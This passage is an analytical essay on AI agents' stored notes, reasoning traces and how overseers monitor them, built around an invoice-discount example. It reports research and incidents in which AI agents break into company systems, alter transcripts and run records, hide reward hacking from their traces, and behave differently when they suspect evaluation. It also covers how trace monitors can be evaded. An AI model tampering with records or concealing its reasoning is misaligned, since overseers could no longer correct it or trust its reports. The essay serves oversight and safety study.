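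Agents can share a store without sharing a context. Anthropic explains that agents in a Claude Code team coordinate through a shared task list, but each has its own context window. Likewise, a subagent, which the main agent starts to handle part of a job, does not normally receive the main conversation's auto memory.

A note in a shared store may also fail to reach the agents that need it. Zhang and colleagues examined 19 records of past work, each relevant to one or more of 48 later tasks. With the best of three memory systems, 79% of the records reached all their related tasks on the first retrieval. Some tasks never received the relevant record.

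### Which arrangements meet the conditions

How well the 3% note meets the three conditions depends on where it is stored:

| Where the 3% note is | Organization | Speed | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file loaded at the start | No search needed | No lookup needed | Reaches the model every time, but the model may ignore it |
| Loaded part of MEMORY.md | No search needed | No lookup needed | As above |
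| Topic file listed in MEMORY.md | Good if the list is clear | Costs at least one tool call | Only if the model opens the file |
| Directory for the memory tool | Depends on the names of the files | Costs several tool calls | The prompt tells the model to look, but the model chooses what to open |
| Codex memories | Depends on what the background process kept | No lookup needed once loaded | Reaches the model if the feature is on and the note was kept |
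| Shared store | Depends on the names and descriptions | Costs tool calls | Only if the model opens the file |

Notes that load automatically meet the conditions most easily, because the agent doesn't have to search for them. But an agent can't load everything this way. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines for each CLAUDE.md file, since longer files take up more of the context window and Claude follows them less reliably. A company with notes on thousands of suppliers has to leave most of those notes on disk, where the agent uses them only if the model looks for them.

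When agents share a store, we need to distinguish a file from the copy that an agent has loaded. Suppose two agents are working on the supplier question. The first opens the note and reads 3%. A colleague then corrects the shared file to 2%, and the second agent opens it. The first agent still has the old text in its context window and reports an overpayment of $1,000, while the second reports $495. Once the first agent has read the note, its calculation depends on the copy in its context and the file is only the source of that copy, so the correction can't affect its answer unless it opens the file again.

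## Evidence on whether a model treats a text as its own

Otto's notebook entries count among his beliefs partly because he endorses them automatically. For an AI agent, endorsing a text could mean recognizing it as the agent's own or relying on it, whoever wrote it. Experiments can test the two separately, and models are much better at relying on texts than at recognizing their own.

### A word planted in the model's reply

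In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a Claude model would treat a single word as its own. Lindsey showed the model an ordinary sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually answered that the word was an accident.

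The model could reach that conclusion in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out from scratch what it would have said, and find that "bread" doesn't fit. Or it could check the internal values it computed when it first read the sentence, which contain something like a plan for the reply, and find nothing about bread.

Lindsey altered the earlier activations to test whether they mattered. The difference between the network's activations on a prompt about one word and its average activations on many other prompts roughly represents that word. Lindsey added this difference for "bread" to the activations at the sentence's tokens, before the planted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. The text was the same in both runs, so the altered activations must have changed the model's answer.

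Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, nor did adding the right pattern only after the planted reply. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. In a different test in the same paper, those two models succeeded about 20% of the time at noticing and naming a concept that Lindsey had added to their activations.

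Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, and added patterns never occur in ordinary use. The mechanism could also be quite narrow, since the network could produce the result just by comparing a word with what it had earlier been about to output.

Two studies of open models support the finding that models can notice added concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traced the ability to post-training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could often tell that something was wrong without being able to identify it.

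Lindsey's planted-word test is relevant to past endorsement, the condition that Clark and Chalmers were unsure about. A model that draws on its earlier activations is checking, in a limited way, whether it was already inclined to say the word. It can do this only within one conversation. When an agent loads last week's note about the 3% discount, the activations that led up to the note are gone, and the software no longer has the conversation it would need to rebuild them. The agent has to judge the note by its content, its style or any information the harness provides about its author.

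### Longer passages and edited traces

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study with researchers from AISI, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether models notice planted text. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then planted a passage arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and recorded whether it had gone along with the planted preference.

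Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9–35% of these passages, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had really written. It often returned to its usual preference without recognizing the passage as foreign, or recognized the passage and followed it anyway:

| Where the planted text was | Recognized it but followed it | Didn't recognize it but resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 11% | 25% |
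| The start of its answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Recognition depended mainly on style. When another model reworded the planted reasoning, Claude models recognized it much more often but were not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the passage went against the model's usual preference. A model that goes back to indie games may therefore be expressing that preference again without treating the passage as someone else's.

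The wording of the question also made a large difference. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 recognized 95% of the passages planted in its reasoning. But when the researchers replaced turns in ordinary conversations and simply asked models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the change, and only rarely. Some models judged authorship by irrelevant evidence. GPT-5.2, for instance, was more likely to claim programming work as its own if the work had succeeded.

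Closed models don't let outsiders write in their actual reasoning, so for these models Wang and colleagues used a visible block labeled as thinking. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the real traces of four open models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2. They altered half of the traces and warned the models that someone might have done so. The models' accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

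The models were also about as good at detecting changes to another model's trace as to their own, so they probably noticed that something looked odd, not that the text wasn't theirs. In a further test, when told what kind of change to look for and asked where it was, they found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5–89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. This is reassuring for experiments that corrupt a trace and check whether the answer changes, because open models, at least, seldom seem to suspect the edit.

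Models also have trouble recognizing their own finished writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most of them hardly ever claim a text as their own, so they are usually right about other models' texts and nearly always wrong about theirs. Some earlier studies had more success, according to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025). In one of them, Ackerman and colleagues found a direction in the activations of a small Llama model that they could use to make it claim or disclaim arbitrary texts. Models also make the opposite error. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), ten open models claimed, in 25.3% of cases on average, that they had intended replies planted by an attacker.

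### Working from another model's trace

A model that can't tell whose trace it is reading may still be able to use it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models the traces of three stronger open models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the weaker models solved 16–46% on their own and the stronger ones solved 70–84%. With complete traces, the weaker models came within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger ones on average. The remaining gap was 0.46 points on a broad knowledge test and 3.63 points on logic puzzles.

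A complete trace usually contains the answer, so the weaker models might only have copied it. To test this, the researchers divided each trace into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. When the weaker models had to answer the mathematics problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point, so they were building on another model's unfinished work.

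*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that as little as a fifth of another model's reasoning trace helped weaker models answer questions they had failed, and that traces transferred better within a model family than between families. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) found that a model can often continue a partly finished trace from another model in the same family.

These studies show that a model can use a reasoning trace it had no part in writing, just as Otto's twin brother Ingo can use Otto's notebook in Gertler's example. A model's ability to use a written step is therefore little evidence that the step belongs to that model in particular. The studies don't show that a model works equally well from its own trace and from an equally good one by another model, because the borrowed traces mostly came from stronger reasoners.

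### What changes when a model is told it wrote the text

Even when a model can't recognize who wrote a text, a label naming the author can affect how the model treats it. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and presented each model with a position it had not favored, labeled as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer this position to its original one in 91% of cases when the label named GPT-4o itself, 44% when it named the user and 17% when it named another AI. Most of this effect depended on the word "your" in the phrase "your previous answer".

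The effect was much weaker in the five newer models. They adopted a position presented as their own earlier answer in 12–42% of cases, 5–27 percentage points more often than one attributed to another AI. Once a model had adopted the position, its supposed source no longer affected whether the model kept it. Seven of the eight models kept 26–47% of the adopted positions when given an argument for their original answer. Wang and Koch compare this with people's tendency to defend positions they have committed to.

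*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the case of a stored note. After answering exam questions correctly, each of seven models read an argument for a wrong option. The same model had written that argument on request in a separate session. When the prompt named no author, the models abandoned the correct answer 48.7% of the time on average. The rate rose by 7.1 percentage points when the prompt added that the model had produced the argument in an earlier session. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

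That increase could come from reasonable doubt rather than loyalty to one's own words, since someone who learns that she reached a different answer last week has some reason to doubt today's. The researchers also compared the label with no label, not with a label naming someone else, so part of the effect may come from naming any author.

Other comparisons do name another author. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs attributed to other models. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found a difference in the same direction across 40 model versions, but it was only about 0.1 points on a seven-point reliability scale. When they compared how models handled mistakes, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the errors may have been too easy to reveal any difference.

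A model would therefore probably trust a memory file headed "notes you wrote last week" a little more than an unsigned one, even if the heading were false.

### When a tool contradicts what the model knows

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked small open models 542 factual questions and recorded what they answered from memory. They then asked again, this time supplying a tool result that they knew to be right or wrong. The table gives the results for the four models that developers had trained to follow instructions:

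| Model's own answer | Tool's answer | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept their own answer in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases |

A model with 70 billion parameters did slightly better, keeping 21% of its right answers. Two annotators read 120 responses in which models had followed a tool's wrong answer, and none mentioned the disagreement. In two of four model families, the researchers could still find the right answer near the top of the model's internal representation while the model repeated the tool's wrong answer.

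The models had some reason to defer to the tool. They had to guess when they didn't know an answer, and one of the Llama models was right from memory on only about 30% of the questions. Most real tools are far more reliable than that, though the tool in the experiment was wrong at least as often as it was right. Asking this Llama model to judge which source was more likely to be correct made it keep its own right answers 32 percentage points more often, but also made it follow correct tools 9 points less often.

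The researchers also presented the same value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result. One model then followed wrong values 35 points less often, a second did so 11 points less often, and the other three hardly changed. Some models may therefore be more likely to follow a note when they open it through a memory tool, whether or not they wrote it.

Varlamov and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so leading agents may behave differently. In Mainen's experiment, GPT-4o-mini relied on its training instead, but it usually hadn't opened a page of facts. Varlamov and colleagues, by contrast, put the tool's answer directly into the context.

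Checking a result against memory won't catch every problem. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists causes of conflict including outdated data, incorrect results, and misuse of the tool, such as passing it the wrong arguments. If the invoice agent mistakenly looks up a supplier with a similar name, the ledger will return an accurate figure for the wrong company.

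### Developers' rules on tool results

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat such material. OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions inside them as information, not commands. The 2025 versions treat the assistant's own earlier messages the same way. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise directs the model to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information. It allows Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but asks it to be more skeptical of unreliable websites.

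Under these rules, an agent can believe a result without obeying it. If the ledger returns $49,985, the agent may reasonably use the figure. If the ledger returns an instruction to pay the supplier another $5,000, the agent should note the instruction but not act on it unless someone with authority has asked for the payment. Otto has no such rule for his notebook, so he buys milk if he reads a note in it to do so.

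A safe agent therefore has to withhold some of the trust that helps make Otto's notebook part of his mind. The small models in Varlamov and colleagues' study endorse tool results almost automatically, and the researchers count much of that behavior as failure. If automatic endorsement were enough for belief, there would be more reason to say these models believe the tool's answer than the one they learned in training, because they usually give up the learned answer when the two conflict.

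### Whether people trust their own memories automatically

People don't accept everything they seem to remember. A person may wonder, for example, whether she locked the door or only meant to. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for judging where a memory came from, and much of it happens quickly and without deliberation. In 2012, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian used research on source monitoring to argue that automatic endorsement is a poor description of biological memory. If he is right, Otto's unquestioning trust in his notebook makes it less like ordinary memory, and an agent that sometimes doubts its notes is closer to the human case than Otto is.

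This weakens the contrast between Otto and a safe agent, especially for facts. People mostly trust a memory unless something seems wrong with it, which is roughly how Anthropic wants Claude to treat an established tool. But people can often judge a memory partly by how it comes to mind, such as how vividly. The check in Lindsey's experiment similarly depends on the model's own earlier states. A ledger figure has no such history inside the model, so the agent has to compare it with other evidence, as a person would check a bank statement.

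The contrast is stronger for instructions. People rarely ask whether someone else planted their intention to buy milk, because others can't write directly into their memories as they can into many agents' files. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude that channels only it can write to are usually more secure than those that users or operators can write to, but that it should never assume any channel is completely secure. An agent could therefore trust a discount note in a file that only it can edit almost as readily as Otto trusts his notebook. If other agents and employees could also edit the file, the agent would have good reason to check who last changed the note before applying the 3% discount.

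## What this implies for overseeing reasoning traces

People who oversee an agent also have to decide how far to trust a written record, usually its reasoning trace. According to AISI, one frontier model typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text it uses to plan them. If the monitor flags a response, the developer can examine it more closely, block it or replace it with a safer action.

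*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why traces may be worth monitoring. The first, necessity, is that a model may need to write out its reasoning to complete the task. The second, propensity, is that it may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

The difference matters most when an overseer finds nothing wrong. If a harmful plan would take more sequential steps than a model can perform without writing, a trace with no sign of the plan is some evidence that there isn't one. If the model could have made the plan without writing, the same clean trace is much weaker evidence, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it can create a false sense of safety. A trace that contains a harmful plan is a warning in both cases.

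The invoice agent probably writes "$50,500" out of propensity, so if its trace doesn't mention a discount, the accountant can't conclude that the agent ignored the discount. She could conclude more if the agent had to apply 4,000 adjustments, each depending on the one before, because it would have to write down some intermediate results.

Even when a model needs its trace to solve a task, overseeing that trace depends partly on the model's habits. Korbak and colleagues claim that transformers must use the trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand the trace by default. The proofs about written steps support the first claim. The second depends on models continuing to use words roughly as people do, a habit they learn from human text.

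Models also need a written trace for fewer tasks as they get better at reasoning without one. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms would need extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. Some harms, such as sending a payment to the wrong account, take hardly any reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case based on monitoring traces also needs tests of which dangerous capabilities a model has without its trace.

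Korbak and colleagues couldn't tell how much of monitoring's early success came from agents needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so anyway. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has since found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when they learn that a monitor is reading it. If the agents' work didn't also get worse, they didn't need the missing text.

### If the trace is part of the deliberation

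If the written subtotal is part of the agent's deliberation, someone who reads it is observing the process itself. An agent's report about its reasoning is reliable only if the agent is honest and knows how it reasoned. A bookkeeper who tells an auditor "I added the three invoices" may be lying or may have forgotten what she did. If the auditor looks at her worksheet and finds the incorrect figure $51,500, he has found a mistake in the sum itself, and the later figures will probably contain it too.

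The way developers train reasoning models gives some support to this view of the trace. Korbak and colleagues explain that much of this training rewards only the final answer, so it shapes the trace only to the extent that the trace contributes to that answer. The trace can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Models have written "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" in their traces.

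If a trace is part of a model's reasoning, then reading the trace is a way of observing that reasoning, but an observer may still see only part of it. Korbak and colleagues compare a trace to a network's activations at one layer, which also don't represent all of its reasoning. A model could write down the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest internally. The words in the trace could also have unusual meanings, as in the private code for the order of the cups.

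*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the trace, separately from coverage, which is how much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail:

- The trace leaves out information that the monitor needs to predict what the model will do.
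- The trace contains the information, but people and other models can't easily understand it.
- The trace is clear, but the monitor still makes the wrong prediction.

All three can happen even if every line of the trace is part of the agent's reasoning. The invoice agent might apply the discount without writing it down, or write it in a form nobody else understands. Or it might write "3% discount" plainly, and the monitor might miss it.

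An agent may also behave differently because it expects an observer. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Even if a trace shows an agent's real reasoning, the agent may work differently when it doesn't expect to be observed.

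The accountant in the invoice example has a further problem, because the thinking panel shows her only another model's summary of the trace. That summary is testimony to her, whether or not the raw trace is part of the agent's deliberation.

### If the trace is only a report or a by-product

Even if Adams and Aizawa's objection is right and a trace isn't part of the agent's reasoning, the trace could still be useful for oversight if the network's internal processing produced both the trace and the answer. A falling barometer, for example, helps predict a storm without helping to cause it, because the same change in air pressure affects both.

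OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. That comparison tests whether traces help overseers detect misbehavior, and traces can do this even if they are not part of the reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* measures the usefulness of a trace by its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. For a given prompt:

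information in the trace = *H*(output | prompt) − *H*(output | prompt, trace)

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. If the accountant knows only the prompt and thinks the agent is equally likely to report an overpayment or an underpayment, her uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the trace always makes her 90% sure of one or the other, and that confidence is accurate, her uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the trace carries about 0.53 bits of information about the output. The formula gives the same value whether the trace caused the output or something else caused both.

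Even an inaccurate report can help an investigator. If the trace gives the 3% discount as the reason for the answer, but the answer never changes when she alters the discount, she learns that the agent's stated reasons are unreliable.

A reasoning trace that is a by-product can change while the agent's conduct stays the same, so an overseer who relies on one has to test it again whenever the developer changes the model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models. A monitor that worked well on the earlier models may therefore miss more of Astra's misbehavior.

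### How far models can shape their traces on instruction

A trace is also less trustworthy if a model can easily change what it writes there. Researchers call this ability controllability and estimate it by giving models instructions about their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction like avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase.

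*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, reports tests of 13 reasoning models, which followed the instructions they were given in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. The models often noticed in the trace that they were failing to comply, but continued to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 61.9% of the time in its final output but only 2.7% of the time in its trace.

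Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning traces, but models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's controllability score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, and promised to report controllability for future frontier models.

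Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, so developers can't rely on it to keep controllability low. The drop in controllability that OpenAI described in March came from a single small model.

According to 凤凰网, AISI reported in December that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces. They still struggled to do so throughout traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI tested models under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

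Low scores also apply only to the models researchers have tested. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its trace than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

These tests measure whether models can follow instructions, not whether they would hide something for reasons of their own. Some also test wording more than content. A model that solves a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" may still have written about chromosomes in other words. If it leaves the subject out completely and still gets the right answer, it may have done that part of the reasoning internally, unless the task is too long to do in a forward pass.

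### When reasoning draws on files and tools

Suppose the accountant obtains the raw trace and finds that the agent calculated a 3% discount on $50,500 as $1,515. The calculation is correct, but the supplier's discount is actually 2%. The mistake is in the memory file, so someone who reads only the trace can't detect it.

Overseeing the trace alone is therefore incomplete, whether or not minds can extend into files. An overseer who ignores the note misses part of the deliberation if the note is part of the agent's memory, and one of the causes of the answer if it is only an aid. The definition of monitorability in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is broad enough to cover such notes, because it includes actions, outputs and "other available evidence".

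To find out where the mistake came from, she needs a record of who wrote the note and who changed it. She also needs the exact text the harness loaded, because someone may have corrected the file after the agent read it. If a background process wrote the note, the record should identify the process's model and the conversation the note came from. She needs the agent's query to the ledger too, in case it named the wrong supplier.

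The agent shouldn't be able to change these records. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the alterations it found were small, but it couldn't rule out having missed better ones. In a later case, OpenAI reported that Astra agents had tried to alter records of their runs, but METR found no evidence that they had altered their reasoning.

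Investigators may also need access to the model. METR couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without access, nobody can change a line of the agent's trace to test whether the agent relied on it.

The law does little to ensure that this evidence survives. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. *When the agent becomes a witness*, ComplexDiscovery's guide for people who handle legal evidence, warns that companies' choices about what to record and keep determine years in advance which questions people can answer from the record. A company that keeps only final answers could show that its agent reported a $1,000 overpayment, but not that the error came from the discount note.

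### Editing a trace or training on it

Clark and Chalmers end *The extended mind* by suggesting that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally significant as interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, tearing out a page damages his memory as well as his property.

Similarly, if an agent's trace is part of its deliberation, an overseer who changes "$51,500" to "$50,500" while the agent is working corrects a step in its reasoning. The answer then comes partly from her, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done alone. Whether she has also wronged the agent depends on whether it has interests of its own, and the status of its trace doesn't settle that.

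The timing of an edit matters too. If she changes the same figure in a saved log after the agent has answered, the calculation is already over, so she changes only the evidence unless a later run reads the log. Whenever she edits the summary in the thinking panel, she changes only the evidence, because the reasoning model never receives the summary.

Training on traces always changes a model's weights, but it is hard to tell whether it changes how the model behaves or only what it writes. Korbak and colleagues say that training a model to write shorter traces, use valid steps or avoid offensive content may make its traces reflect its decisions less faithfully, but might also make the model reason more safely. Safer reasoning is more likely if the model relies on the text that the training changes.

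Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, has evidence from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. Researchers looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by a relative 26% |
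| Terms related to hacking in the trace | Fell by a relative 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The pressure therefore seems to have made the model write less about hacking without stopping it from hacking. The result also suggests that the model could hack without the words it dropped, although this was only one small run.

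Training can affect traces unintentionally. If the same weights produce the trace and the answer, rewarding answers that look good may also change the trace. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing traces to users, partly because companies that show them might feel pressure to make them look safe.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning traces during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have made those models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts the evidence and judges that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

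Training can also make reasoning traces easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), who co-wrote *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful, for instance by compressing them, and monitorability improved in all three.

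*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that when its training method was used on models with normal traces, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses and the traces became more relevant to the final answers. So a developer may be able to turn a trace that is close to a by-product into one the model relies on. Whether a trace is part of a model's reasoning therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model. The paper leaves open how well these gains would survive further training.

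### Who is responsible for a stored note

If the agent applies 3% when the true discount is 2%, it reports an overpayment of $1,000 instead of $495, and the company asks the supplier for $505 too much. Someone, or an earlier session of the agent, wrote "3%" in the file. The harness operator decided when to load the file and who could edit it, and the developer trained the model to trust such notes.

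When a false note leads an agent to make a mistake, responsibility depends more on what each person controlled and could have known than on whether the note is part of the agent's mind. If a prankster changed the address in Otto's notebook, the prankster would be to blame for sending Otto to the wrong street, whether or not the entry was one of Otto's beliefs. Classifying a note as the agent's memory rather than an aid is therefore a weak reason to hold the agent's operator responsible instead of whoever supplied the note.

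By that standard, a colleague who typed the wrong rate is responsible for the error. The operator bears some responsibility if it let anyone edit the file and had no way to check the changes. The developer's share is larger if a user gave the correct rate and the model saved the wrong one, especially if the developer knew the model often did this. When the model writes the note, the agent may use it before anyone has read it, so the operator's decision to allow automatic memory matters more.

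In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems that people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't make their systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize. They mention an incident in which Anthropic agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. To assign responsibility for an act like that, investigators would need to know whether the false information came from the model, a tool or someone's instructions.

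They would also have to identify which system acted. *How to Count AIs*, a law article about liability, notes that what looks like one agent is often a group of instances running on several models. One model might write the discount note, another might merge it with older notes, and a third might apply it. A record that names only "the agent" would not show which model did each step.

Even a complete record may not make anyone criminally liable. According to Just Security, criminal law typically requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or willfully, and someone who helped must usually have intended to further the crime. If an agent causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw, there may be no obvious person to punish. The discount error doesn't raise this problem because it is an ordinary business dispute, but it would if the false note had led the agent to report the supplier to the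 police for fraud.

### Whether overseers need only reliability

An overseer might reply that she only needs to know how often the trace leads her to the right conclusion. Doctors relied on fever as a sign of infection long before they understood what caused it. She could likewise test a monitor on cases where she knows what the agent did, and use it if its error rate is low enough. OpenAI defines monitorability by how well overseers can identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. That definition doesn't require the trace to be part of the reasoning.

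The Hugging Face incident illustrates this position. OpenAI wasn't running its trace monitoring on those agents, but according to the company's report, which Henry quotes, the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That early alert would have been just as valuable if the trace were only a by-product.

Overseers measure a trace's reliability in one set of conditions and depend on it in others. In Google's training run, a monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the trace would have caught 88.8% of all hacks at the beginning, but only 63.6% at the end. An overseer who tested it at the beginning and relied on that result later would have been too confident. To judge whether a past success rate still applies, she needs to know why the trace was reliable. If the model couldn't do the task without writing, she can expect the trace to contain the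 information it uses until it gets better at working without writing. If the model wrote the information down only from habit, further training could end the habit at any time.

She also can't learn enough about rare disasters from error rates, because there are too few cases to count. Korbak and colleagues add that most of the risk may come from an attacker or a misaligned agent trying to evade the monitor, and such cases may differ from those in an ordinary test.

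This reply shows that overseers need to understand how the trace is connected to the agent's behavior, but that connection is causal. Adams and Aizawa could accept that a model can't solve a problem without its trace, deny that the trace is part of its thinking, and trust the trace just as much as Clark would. An overseer doesn't need to resolve their dispute to predict what an agent will do.

She still has to decide what to test. If she tests the model with an empty memory directory and the company then deploys it with thousands of notes, her results may not apply. People who think the notes are part of the agent would say she tested a different agent. Someone who cares only about reliability would say she tested the model under the wrong conditions. Both would tell her to repeat the test with the notes.

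### What to do with each record in the invoice example

| Record | What an overseer may infer | What to preserve | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw trace, including "$50,500" | The agent wrote this figure before it answered, but may not have used it | The full trace, or its encrypted form if that is all the developer provides, and the version of the model | Whether the figure matches the invoices, and whether changing it changes the answer |
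| The summary in the thinking panel | What another model wrote about the trace | The summary, with a label that distinguishes it from the trace | Whether it agrees with the raw trace, if anyone can read that |
| The 3% note in the memory file | The rate was available to the agent if it opened or loaded the file | Every version of the note, with the author and time of each change | The supplier's contract, and who could edit the file |
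| The copy of the note in the context window | The agent received the 3% rate, but may not have applied it | The exact text that the harness loaded, and when | Whether changing the rate to 2% changes the answer to $495 |
| The query to the ledger | What the agent asked for | The exact query and its time | Whether it named the right supplier and invoices |
| The ledger's result, $49,985 | What the ledger software returned at that time | The result, and the ledger entries behind it | The company's bank records |
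| The final answer, $1,000 | What the agent reported, but not how it got there | The answer, and any action that people or software took because of it | The calculation, using figures from the invoices, contract and bank records |
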